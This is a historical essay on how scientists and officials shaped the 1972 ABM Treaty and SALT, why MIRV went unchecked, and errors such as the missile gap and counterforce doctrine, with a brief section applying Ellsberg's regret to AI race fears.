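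Rotblat remembered Millionshchikov changing his mind more slowly. He told Spencer that Millionshchikov defended the Soviet position in India and again in Venice, the next conference Rotblat described, but in Venice he kept asking for more detail about how defenses would affect the arms race. Rotblat came to think that Millionshchikov was arguing the American side with the generals in Moscow and the generals' side at Pugwash, so that he could take the answers home. Some time later, Millionshchikov accepted the American position completely.

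The two stories are compatible. Millionshchikov may have started to take the idea seriously by the summer of 1964 but still needed better arguments when the Venice conference met in April 1965. Both stories come from interviews given about 30 years later, though, and Rotblat misdated the Indian meeting by a year.

Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, organised the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group with Millionshchikov. It split off from Pugwash in 1964 and brought together a few scientists from the two countries, some of whom advised their governments. The two sides had more time to talk and could keep returning to the same problem, because they did not have to deal with dozens of countries' concerns as a Pugwash conference did.

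In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann says that Doty, Kaysen and George Kistiakowsky also discussed missile defense with fairly senior officials. He thought the idea of a ban caught on a little in both governments. In 1967 Robert McNamara raised it with the Soviet premier at the Glassboro summit.

Artsimovich, who worked on nuclear fusion, joined Pugwash's governing committee in 1963. Spencer considered him and Millionshchikov important in the missile-defense discussions. Artsimovich thought official diplomacy had become an "outdated chariot," and he was more willing than most Soviet delegates to disagree openly. There is less evidence about what he told Soviet leaders than about Millionshchikov's conversations with the Americans.

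### Did Soviet leaders learn the idea or find their own reasons?

*The emergence of cooperation* treats arms control as an American idea that spread to the Soviet Union. Millionshchikov gave this view some support in September 1972, when he drafted a report for the Academy on Pugwash's first 15 years. He wrote that governments had taken up several of Pugwash's proposals, and he gave it some credit for six agreements, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the SALT limits on offensive missiles. Evangelista found the draft among Millionshchikov's papers. Millionshchikov was writing for colleagues, not for a Western audience, but he had spent years on Pugwash and had reason to say it had been worthwhile.

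Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to limit the arms race. In May 1960 Khrushchev said that "missiles are not cucumbers," because people could not eat them and a country needed only so many to ward off an attack. He knew without advice from experts such as Schelling that weapons were expensive. By the time SALT opened in 1969, the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles, so it could accept limits without having to remain behind. After the Americans announced their own missile defense in 1967, the Soviet Union faced a costly competition with a richer country that was ahead in electronics.

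A Soviet scientist could reach the same conclusion without going to Pugwash. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in favour of an American proposal to halt missile defenses. Spencer remarks in Adams, *Reflections 1957-2003*, that Sakharov seemed hardly aware that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov were his allies. But the idea was not entirely Sakharov's own, since he was responding to the American proposal.

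The American arguments are the most likely cause of Millionshchikov's change of mind. Parity and cost do not explain it very well, because the Soviet Union was still far behind in missiles in the summer of 1964 and defenses had not suddenly become more expensive since the winter. Soviet leaders, however, could have agreed to the ABM Treaty to save money or to stop a better American system, even if they still thought that defending cities was a good idea.

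In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study for readers interested in funding unofficial diplomacy, Rani found only weak evidence that the Soviet scientists had changed their government's position. She thought Soviet leaders were already strongly inclined to accept limits and that the scientists gave them another reason to do so. She still called Pugwash a big win, and one reader objected that this was hard to reconcile with her findings. Von Hippel more cautiously writes that Soviet leaders came to accept the treaty "in part" because of the scientists' discussions.

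Better evidence may be hard to find. Kraft and Sachse explain that Pugwash's leaders preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and that many government records on nuclear policy are still secret. Confidentiality helped delegates speak freely, but it also left historians with few written records.

### The charge that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda

Western critics called the scientists naive, or communist "stooges," and suspected that Pugwash was a front that claimed to be independent but served Moscow. They had some grounds for this, because the Soviet government saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. Western delegates could criticise their own governments freely, but Soviet delegates could not campaign against Soviet policy at home, so a joint appeal for restraint could put more public pressure on Washington than on Moscow.

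Khrushchev, for example, combined the sealed-station proposal, which came from scientists on both sides, with a very low number of inspections. This let him present the Americans as unreasonable for wanting more.

Eaton became an embarrassment as well. He was friendly with Khrushchev and publicly urged cooperation with the Soviet Union, so the American Pugwash group eventually refused his money. The group then had trouble finding new funding because other donors preferred less controversial causes.

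The organisers tried to protect Pugwash's reputation, but their efforts did little to satisfy the critics. They were wary of the word "peace," which many Westerners associated with Soviet propaganda, and they invited Western scientists with a range of political views, including some with government connections. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped plan the first conference, stepped back so that his politics would not harm Pugwash.

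Pugwash's defenders could reply that the Soviet delegates were worth talking to because of their closeness to their government. A dissident might have spoken more honestly but could not have taken an argument to the generals. The Western organisers knew about the briefings and the minders, and they challenged the Soviet side when a translation or a paper looked wrong. The charge of propaganda also doesn't fit what happened over missile defense. Soviet policy in 1964 favoured defending cities, and if Rotblat was right, the head of the Soviet delegation went home and argued against it.

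## From missile defense to SALT, 1964–1972

Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued at Udaipur in 1964 against defending cities from missiles, but they had not yet persuaded their own government. The Army had been developing interceptors since the 1950s, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy them. The argument took eight years to move from expert papers into a treaty. The officials who got it into the treaty did much less about MIRVs, which engineers were developing during the same years.

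### McNamara turns against missile defense

Robert McNamara had at first held off on deploying a missile defense because the Army's early system could not distinguish warheads from decoys. A newer design, Nike-X, had better radars and a second, faster interceptor, so this objection was weakening. The question became how the Soviet Union would respond. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force general in the Pentagon's research office, compared the cost of an American defense with the cost of overcoming it. He found that the Soviet Union could overcome it for much less, and that the gap widened as the United States tried to save more people.

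In October 1964 Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who both knew the secret evidence from their time in government, made a related argument in *Scientific American*. They were mainly defending a complete test ban, which Edward Teller had opposed partly because it would hold back missile defense. They replied that the attacker would keep the advantage whether or not testing continued. Wiesner and York wrote that both superpowers were gaining military power but losing security, and they saw no technical solution.

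Thomas Schelling later claimed some credit for McNamara's position. He told The Harvard Crimson in 1970 that the country might have built a missile defense years earlier "except that something got into Secretary McNamara," and explained that people from Harvard's Center for International Affairs had reached several of McNamara's key subordinates. This is plausible, since John McNaughton and Henry Rowen had both worked for McNamara. But McNamara also had Kent's figures and a budget to protect, so he might have reached the same conclusion without Harvard.

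His staff were still making similar calculations in 1967. According to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968* (2012), McNamara estimated that if the United States defended 25 cities and the Soviet Union did not respond, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill 20 million Americans. If the Soviet Union responded by adding 250 missiles, the strike would kill 90 million.

The Chiefs answered that a heavy defense would make Soviet leaders less confident of a successful attack. This was reasonable, because even an imperfect defense can worry an attacker. But the Chiefs offered no calculations to show that the Soviet Union could not cheaply restore its confidence by adding missiles. Poole, who wrote his history for the Joint Chiefs' history office, concluded that the two sides spent these years arguing without answering each other's arguments.

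### The scientists and the president

By the end of 1966 McNamara could not delay much longer on missile defense. He told Johnson in a draft memorandum that the Soviet Union was building missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast and had begun to deploy a defense around Moscow. China had also demonstrated a nuclear missile. According to notes published by the Office of the Historian, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs still disagreed on five issues, including missile defense, when they met Johnson in Texas on 6 December.

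In January 1967 McNamara brought the current and former presidential science advisers, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Donald Hornig, to meet Johnson and the Chiefs. The current and former heads of Pentagon research, including York, came too. McNamara asked the scientists whether a defense against a Soviet attack would work and whether the country should deploy it. None recommended deploying it, though they were less united about a small defense against China.

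McNamara was politically exposed because he disagreed with all the Joint Chiefs. He was safer because scientists who had served three presidents agreed with him, and Poole thinks the support of nearly the whole scientific community helped him keep Johnson on his side.

The political pressure for a missile defense remained. When General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and McNamara argued opposing cases before a House committee in March, most members found Wheeler more persuasive. McNamara also knew that Johnson would not go into the 1968 election without announcing some kind of defense, because opponents could accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap."

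So McNamara made a secret deal with Johnson, according to Morton Halperin's memoir, *Arms Control: A Twenty-Five-Year Perspective* (1983). McNamara accepted money for missile defense in the budget. In return, Johnson agreed that McNamara could announce the deployment in his own way, that it would go ahead only if the Soviet Union refused to agree to a ban, and that the United States would seriously try to negotiate one. Halperin, who had joined the Pentagon in 1966 at the age of 28, considered the deal the origin of the first serious American effort to limit strategic weapons by agreement.

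### Kosygin at Glassboro

Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. At lunch on the first day, Johnson had McNamara explain the case for limiting missile defenses. According to The Foreign Service Journal, this was the first time Americans had made that case directly to Soviet leaders.

Kosygin was unconvinced. He said offensive weapons were the real cause of the trouble, and that he had been shocked when McNamara argued in a recent speech that they were cheaper than defenses. Poole quotes him calling this "a commercial approach to a moral problem." McNamara replied that he wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. Johnson asked several times when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts, but Kosygin would not name a date. Read, the State Department's executive secretary, wrote in a summary that Kosygin wanted to settle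 Vietnam and the Middle East first.

Kosygin may not have rejected the theory. Earlier that year, he had told British officials that his government had made no final decision on missile defense, according to a record in the National Security Archive. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later told an American privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara make his case in front of so many people. He also indicated that officials in Moscow had long been debating the subject and that diplomats there struggled to answer the military's technical arguments, according to another record in the archive. Kosygin could hardly have agreed over lunch while his government was still undecided. Mikhail Millionshchikov had needed months and several conversations to accept the same idea.

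Kosygin's demand to include offensive weapons was also close to what the two sides eventually agreed to. By 1970 they had switched positions, and the Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defenses alone while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

After Glassboro, Johnson was unwilling to delay missile defense any longer. On 18 September McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defense against China, in a speech that was mostly a warning about the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons. The speech emphasized restraint so heavily that many listeners thought the deployment had been added at the last minute. Hardly anyone objected that the United States was offering to give up a defense against China in return for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

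### How the Joint Chiefs came to accept a proposal

Johnson now needed a proposal. Until then, American officials had often written disarmament proposals to look good in public. Halperin discovered this as a consultant in the early 1960s, when Washington wanted to cut each side's armed forces to 2.5 million people and Moscow wanted to cut them to 2.1 million. He was asked whether 2.3 million would be acceptable, and found that nobody had studied what the American figure would mean for the country's defenses. Many proposals also contained what he called a "joker," usually a demand for inspections that Soviet leaders were sure to refuse.

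The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) formally had primary responsibility for arms control, and its largest success under Johnson was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to its own history. But Halperin, by then a deputy assistant secretary in ISA, ran much of the work on the new proposal from the Pentagon. The Chiefs thought of ACDA as an advocate for agreements and would have been suspicious of a draft from there. They also had a near veto, because the Senate would not approve a treaty they opposed. Inside the Pentagon, Halperin could work with their officers before they settled on a position.

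The Chiefs helped by taking the task seriously. Wheeler bypassed their existing arms control staff and created a new office under General Royal Allison, an Air Force officer known as a good analyst. A temporary team in the defense secretary's office worked with Allison, the State Department, ACDA and the CIA. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Committee of Principals that Johnson wanted a serious proposal.

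The hardest problem was verification. The Chiefs had insisted that any limit be one whose violation the United States was certain to detect. An officer therefore told Halperin that the agreement could not cover missile submarines, because the Soviet Union might build a few in secret. Halperin asked him how many the Soviet Union had, and how many it would have in ten years without an agreement. The answers were about nine and 50. He then asked how many it could add under a freeze before the United States was certain to notice, and the officer said three. Leaving submarines out would therefore allow 41 more, and including them would allow two. (Halperin reconstructed these numbers from memory and gave them only as rough approximations.)

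The Joint Chiefs stopped demanding certainty that cheating would be detected. They agreed to compare the cheating that might go undetected with what the Soviet Union would build without an agreement. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had not wanted to rely on spy satellites to monitor a treaty, because the government might have to reveal the satellites' capabilities to prove a violation. In the spring of 1968 he agreed that the CIA would do the monitoring.

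The resulting proposal would freeze the number of offensive missile launchers and limit both sides to an equal, low number of defensive ones. It did not require on-site inspection or limit MIRVs. Halperin did not explain in his memoir why it left out MIRVs, but a fight over them would probably have cost him the Chiefs' support. The Chiefs reported, with one exception by the head of the Navy, that the proposal would improve American security. Halperin called their report a watershed.

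Poole gives ACDA more credit. He describes the final version as ACDA's proposal, changed to meet three of the Chiefs' objections. He also thinks the Chiefs had no real choice about inspection once intelligence officials had concluded that satellites could count launchers. Halperin's arguments probably made it easier for the Chiefs to accept this, but he could make those arguments only because satellites had improved.

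Johnson planned to announce on 21 August 1968 that he would go to Leningrad to open the talks. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and he called off the announcement. He kept trying to arrange a summit until December, but President-elect Nixon would not take part. Wheeler refused a suggestion that month to disband Allison's office, so the Chiefs still had a staff that understood the subject when Nixon took over. In 1969 Halperin and Allison attended a White House meeting on options for the talks, along with Spurgeon Keeny of ACDA and Philip Farley of the State Department, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

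### The Senate comes within one vote

Scientists had argued against missile defense for years, but much of the public became interested only in late 1968, when the Army began choosing Sentinel sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. Physicists from nearby universities and laboratories spoke at local meetings, where they could explain why the interceptors might not protect anyone.

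The residents and the scientists had different objections. Many residents only wanted the missiles moved somewhere else, and in March 1969 Nixon moved them. His new program, Safeguard, would mainly defend missile silos in thinly populated states. Safeguard was also harder for arms controllers to oppose in principle, because protecting missiles that can retaliate is consistent with Schelling's theory.

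Hans Bethe, York, Wolfgang Panofsky and other scientists who testified in the Senate that spring therefore concentrated on whether Safeguard could protect the missile silos. It used components designed to protect cities, and its few large radars were much easier to destroy than the silos. An attacker could hit the radars first and blind the whole system. The critics also feared that Safeguard would grow into a defense of cities.

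The administration had consulted few outside scientists. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told the senators he had talked to Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that they had merely run into each other at an airport.

Safeguard also had expert defenders, including Teller and Albert Wohlstetter, who had spent much of his career on protecting American forces from attack. Wohlstetter calculated that without a defense, only about 5 percent of the Minuteman missiles might survive a Soviet strike in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, a scientist who had worked at ACDA, put the figure at about a quarter. They disagreed over details that few senators could judge, such as how hard the silos were and how well the attacker could replace missiles that failed. The opponents of arms control were also training people. Paul Nitze helped found a committee to promote Safeguard and hired several young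 researchers, including Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment. Safeguard's critics had lost, but the result still weakened Nixon, who had wanted a missile defense program to bargain with and now had one that Congress might cancel. Cameron (2020) explains in *What History Can Teach* that the vote showed how hard it would be to win approval for new nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union kept building and did not sign an agreement.

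President Reagan later argued that the ABM Treaty had been possible only because the Senate approved Safeguard. Halperin thought this was half right. Soviet leaders had to fear that Safeguard would grow, but the administration would have had much less reason to negotiate if it had not also feared losing the next vote. A comfortable victory for either side might have made a treaty less likely.

### The delegation and Kissinger's private channel

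The SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and moved back and forth between there and Vienna. The American delegation was full of experience:

- Gerard Smith, the director of ACDA, led it. He had supported the hotline idea at the State Department.
- Nitze represented the secretary of defense.
- Allison represented the Joint Chiefs.
- Harold Brown, one of the physicists who had calculated the size of the test ban network in 1958, was the scientific member.
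- Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, represented the State Department at first.
- Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on Soviet military thinking, was executive officer and senior adviser.

In Washington, dozens of officials prepared the American negotiators' instructions through interagency committees, and each department had its own SALT staff. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired the main committee, the Verification Panel. The panel worked out what American intelligence could detect under each possible limit. Kissinger also met privately with a group of scientists around Paul Doty, his former Harvard colleague.

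But few of these people knew what Kissinger was negotiating. Nixon had reduced the number of people who made decisions, and from early 1971 Kissinger discussed SALT with Dobrynin in secret while the delegation argued about the same questions in Vienna. Smith learned of the private talks only when they were nearly finished. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would sign a treaty on missile defenses together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

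Kissinger's channel broke a deadlock. Halperin disliked Kissinger's secrecy but considered him essential to the agreement, because someone with the president's support had to overrule the departments. The American delegation had itself been sending mixed signals. According to Halperin, the Soviets once chose from an American list of possible ABM limits and were told they had chosen the wrong one.

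Working without the experts also caused problems. Kissinger let Dobrynin believe that the offensive limits might leave out submarine missiles. Three years earlier, Halperin had persuaded the Chiefs to include these missiles, and they still wanted them included. The Americans spent much of the following year getting submarine missiles back into the agreement, and had to accept a high limit on the Soviet side.

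### What the two countries agreed in 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the Interim Agreement was to last five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptor launchers at each site | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
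| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656, or 710 if it retired older missiles | 740, or 950 if it retired older missiles |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

(Cameron gives the American land-based figure as 1,056, but the force consisted of 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 Titans.)

The ABM Treaty allowed each side one missile defense site around its capital and one at a missile field. It banned developing or testing defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The two governments relied on satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. They also set up a joint commission where either side could privately ask about suspicious activity.

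The Soviet Union was allowed more launchers because it was already building more. American officials defended the difference by pointing to their lead in bombers and MIRVs. Senator Henry Jackson, who thought Nixon had conceded too much, made later negotiators promise to seek equal numbers. He also had a say in who replaced Allison as the Chiefs' representative. But the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The treaty won such a large majority partly because people could support it for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that it served disarmament, stability and American advantage at once.

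### Why nobody stopped MIRV

MIRV began partly as an answer to missile defense. If the Soviet Union defended its cities, the United States could overwhelm the defense by putting more warheads on each missile. MIRV also helped McNamara argue against an American ABM system and against buying more missiles. As late as July 1968, Nitze, then deputy secretary of defense, told the Chiefs that more warheads on submarine missiles could deal with even an unexpectedly large Soviet threat.

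The program was highly classified for years. McNamara revealed it to head off demands from the right for new bombers and missiles. According to Halperin, McNamara did not expect arms controllers to object, and almost none did.

The best time to stop MIRV was before it was tested, because each side could monitor a ban on testing from a distance, using radar and other instruments to observe a missile releasing several warheads in flight. After successful tests, neither side could tell from a satellite photograph of a closed silo whether the missile inside carried one warhead or three. The United States first tested its MIRVs on 16 August 1968, a few days before Johnson was due to announce the talks.

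Kistiakowsky and Rathjens argued in *Scientific American* in January 1970 that the United States and the Soviet Union urgently needed to halt MIRV. In April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. Smith and others in the government also wanted a MIRV ban. *Diverting the Arms Race* describes how supporters in the State Department lost to opponents in the White House and the Pentagon.

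That month the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but required on-site inspections, a condition likely to make the Soviet Union refuse. Halperin had kept conditions of this kind out of the 1968 proposal. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. This would have let it catch up technically, and the Americans could not have verified its compliance. Each government could predict that the other would refuse. The United States began deploying MIRVs on land-based missiles in June.

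The ABM Treaty then removed the main public reason for having MIRVs, since there would be no large Soviet defense to overwhelm, but the United States kept deploying them. It eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. These 1,046 launchers could carry about 6,600 warheads without breaking the Interim Agreement. According to Cameron, the administration had spoken of only about 3,200 MIRV warheads by 1977.

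Nixon and Kissinger also expected the American lead in MIRVs to last longer than it did. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and had larger missiles to put them on. James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense that year, worried that Minuteman missiles would one day be "sitting ducks," in the words of the OSD Historical Office. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRV more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

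Arms controllers can fairly say that by then Nixon and Kissinger were not listening to them. Kissinger could hear the scientists' warnings through Doty's group, but he was free to ignore them, and the delegation could not offer more than its instructions allowed. In the years before the tests, however, the community had the access and knowledge it needed to oppose MIRV. From 1966 to 1968 Halperin was in the Pentagon, McNamara and his successor, Clark Clifford, both favoured arms control, and the president wanted an agreement. Schelling's theory already implied that a weapon able to destroy several enemy missiles would make it more tempting to strike first. But most of the community's members in government were busy opposing missile defense and found MIRV useful for that purpose.

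## Errors and dangerous advice

The arms controllers did too little about MIRV. Defense intellectuals, including both arms controllers and their rivals, also gave advice that may have made a nuclear war more likely or more destructive, or that helped prolong a conventional war. Both groups contributed to the best-known mistake, the missile gap.

### The missile gap

In 1957 Eisenhower's government asked the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. The panel decided that the most urgent task was to protect and enlarge the forces that deterred an attack. It presented its *Report to the President* (1957) a month after Sputnik. The report is usually called the Gaither report, after the panel's first director, Rowan Gaither.

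The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and that the American bomber force would be almost completely vulnerable to them. It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, at a time when the defense budget was $38 billion a year. Air defenses, fallout shelters and other protection for civilians would cost another $25 billion.

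The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It also said it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted it.

Two members of the steering committee, William Foster and Jerome Wiesner, later became leading arms controllers. Paul Nitze helped write the text, and Herman Kahn was a consultant.

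In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter took a similar argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror." The arms controllers built much of their theory on his work, though he was their rival in some later disputes. Wohlstetter complained that most writers imagined a Soviet attack that would be easy to survive. He noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. He argued that in a bad enough crisis, its leaders might think a surprise attack less risky than waiting.

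The intelligence behind these warnings was poor. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the missile forecasts to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force intelligence had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it assumed that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists concluded from the tail numbers that the batches were of five. After Sputnik, the Air Force gave up the bomber forecast but kept the number, and the official estimate of November 1957 was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962.

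*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the agencies disagreed widely by 1960. The table compares their forecasts with later estimates of the actual force, from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and another document the department published.

| Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | 1963 |
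|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 (September) | 105–120 (October) |

Satellite photographs were the main reason for the lower figures. They also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. It had built a large missile force, but few of the missiles could reach the United States.

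Some people had doubted the alarm without satellite evidence. The CIA's *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* (1959), an internal memorandum, accepted that the Soviet Union would soon have more ICBMs than the United States. Its author still thought an attack very unlikely, because Soviet planners would have to surprise every bomber base at once. Between a quarter and a third of the bombers could take off at 15 minutes' notice, and the author estimated that at least 100 megatons would fall on the Soviet Union in return. The author also called Soviet casualties in the Second World War an irrelevant comparison, since they had come over years of fighting off an invader.

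Eisenhower was sceptical too. He had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him more confident in resisting the new scare over a missile gap. His critics in Congress did not know this history. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) said the most critical years of the missile gap would probably be 1960 to 1964, and he made it an issue in his presidential campaign.

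The American buildup continued after the gap had disappeared. Early in Kennedy's presidency, the United States planned to build 500 Minuteman missiles, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. It eventually built 1,000. Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the country would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning, though he defended the original decision as reasonable given what he knew. The experts were only partly responsible, since the Air Force had wanted several thousand missiles anyway.

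Wohlstetter's defenders can fairly say that he never asked the United States to match the Soviet Union's missile numbers. He wrote that matching Soviet weapons "misconstrues the nature of the technological race" and that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive an attack. He also criticised the plan to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. In the full text (reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he warned that exposed missiles so close to the Soviet Union might provoke a war. The United States put Jupiters in Turkey anyway, and Khrushchev demanded their removal during the Cuban missile crisis.

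The Gaither panel also gave some good advice. Keeping bombers on alert and building missile submarines sooner would make a surprise attack less tempting whether the Soviet Union had 20 missiles or 500. But the case for 600 American ICBMs depended much more on the forecast of Soviet missiles being right.

### Ellsberg's regret and the AI race

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s and worked on nuclear war plans and command systems. He believed that he and his colleagues were helping to prevent a Soviet attack that might come within a few years. He and Alain Enthoven did not join RAND's generous retirement plan because they doubted they would live to collect. When he learned in 1961 that intelligence had identified only four Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones, he realised that the figures behind years of his work were wrong. He also began to doubt his beliefs about Soviet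 aims, because the Soviet Union had passed up its best chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg wrote that he had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem."

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, used this account in 2022 to warn people working on AI. He saw the same urgency, long hours and sense of secret insight in the AI safety community. Researchers who fear an AI race might still support a crash program if they thought a dangerous rival was about to win. If the rival had no such program, the researchers would have sped up the technology needlessly. Belfield recommended checking for evidence of a rival's effort, such as large purchases of computing power or leading scientists who suddenly stop publishing. He also advised researchers to be wary of secrecy and to remember that a crash program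 could not succeed without them.

Belfield suggested that the missile scare may have brought the American ICBM buildup forward by about five years. This is hard to establish because the United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik. Governments can also underestimate a rival, and Belfield noted that the first Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than American officials had expected. The history is therefore a better reason to find out what a rival is doing than to assume it is doing nothing. AI companies compete openly, so the warning applies mainly to claims about secret or government-run projects.

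### Counterforce and surviving a nuclear war

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn argued that the United States could survive a nuclear war and that preparation would make a large difference. He estimated that the economy might recover in one year if two million Americans died, in 20 years if 40 million died, and in a century if 160 million died. Kahn was mostly a rival of the arms controllers, although he shared some of their ideas.

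Kahn's figures came from studies of damaged industry and radiation. Nobody could test his assumption that the survivors would organise themselves and rebuild. Scientists did not seriously consider until the 1980s that smoke from burning cities might cool the climate. The mathematician James Newman called Kahn's book a moral tract on mass murder. Kahn answered his critics by asking whether they would prefer "a nice emotional mistake." His point was reasonable, because a war that killed two million people would be far less terrible than one that killed 100 million. But a leader who believed his estimates might also take more risks in a crisis. Kennedy promoted fallout shelters in 1961, but the country never built enough of them to test this worry.

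Counterforce had more influence on policy. Wohlstetter and Rowen had asked in 1959 whether threatening cities alone was enough to deter an attack. William Kaufmann, a rival strategist, wanted the United States to aim first at Soviet forces and spare the cities, so that Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American ones. The war plan that Kennedy inherited called for a huge attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, with little chance to stop partway. Kaufmann's alternative might have saved tens of millions of lives.

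McNamara announced a version of it in June 1962, and its problems soon became clear:

- Soviet officials could read the doctrine as a plan for a first strike.
- It set no natural limit on American forces. If planners aim two missiles at each Soviet one, every new Soviet missile justifies two more American missiles.
- It required Soviet leaders to fight a nuclear war with restraint, after losing many of their weapons and perhaps their communications.

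Early in 1963 McNamara told the Air Force to stop using the doctrine to justify new weapons. In public he moved to "assured destruction," the ability to devastate Soviet society after absorbing an attack. This let him say that the country had enough missiles. But the war plans still included many military targets. In 1974 James Schlesinger, who had worked at RAND, revived limited nuclear options as secretary of defense.

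The argument over these ideas continued after the policy ended. Paul Warnke, who ran ACDA under President Carter, said that Wohlstetter "believes in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons." In the introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics*, Zarate calls this reductive and says Wohlstetter wanted to make nuclear war less likely by keeping American forces survivable and under control.

### Bargaining with North Vietnam

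Arms controllers were closer to the decision to bomb North Vietnam. Thomas Schelling had argued that a government could bargain by hurting an opponent a little and threatening to do worse. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he described the American air strikes of August 1964 as a reprisal that fitted the offence. John McNaughton, whom Schelling had taught arms control, by then headed the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs (ISA) and helped plan a campaign of gradually intensifying bombing. Walt Rostow, another former member of the Harvard–MIT seminar, had pressed for bombing the North.

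According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, McNaughton asked Schelling in 1964 what the United States could demand of North Vietnam. The demand had to be something that North Vietnam could do, that Americans could observe, and that North Vietnam could not simply undo once the bombing stopped. The two men talked for more than an hour and could not think of anything. Schelling did advise that if bombing had not worked within about three weeks, it never would. The bombing began in March 1965 and continued, with pauses, until late 1968.

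The theory itself gave reason to expect the campaign to fail. A threat works only if the opponent would rather give in than be hurt, and North Vietnam's leaders cared more about uniting the country than about the factories and bridges they stood to lose. China and the Soviet Union could also replace much of what the bombers destroyed. Pentagon war games in 1964 had pointed to the same problem, and JASON later found that the bombing was not stopping supplies.

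Schelling's defenders can cite his three-week limit on the bombing. In 1970 he also led a group of Harvard professors who told Henry Kissinger that they opposed the invasion of Cambodia. The Joint Chiefs wanted heavier bombing, so the United States would probably have bombed North Vietnam even without a theory of bargaining. Restraint may also have helped keep China from sending combat troops to the South. But the language of signals and pressure made an open-ended campaign look carefully controlled, even though its planners had no clear idea what would end it.

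### Team B

In the 1970s, critics of arms control argued, with some evidence, that American intelligence had become too relaxed about the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963) had found no sign that Moscow was trying to match the number of American long-range weapons, but by 1969 the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles. In articles published from 1974, Wohlstetter used such errors to attack the idea that each side was simply reacting to the other. The historian Michael Howard, quoted by Zarate and Sokolski, thought this did "a great deal of good" but disliked how fiercely Wohlstetter pursued his opponents.

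In 1976 the CIA let outside experts see its secret evidence and write a competing assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives, known as Team B, which included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Almost all the members already thought the official estimates were too mild, so the panel represented rivals of the arms controllers.

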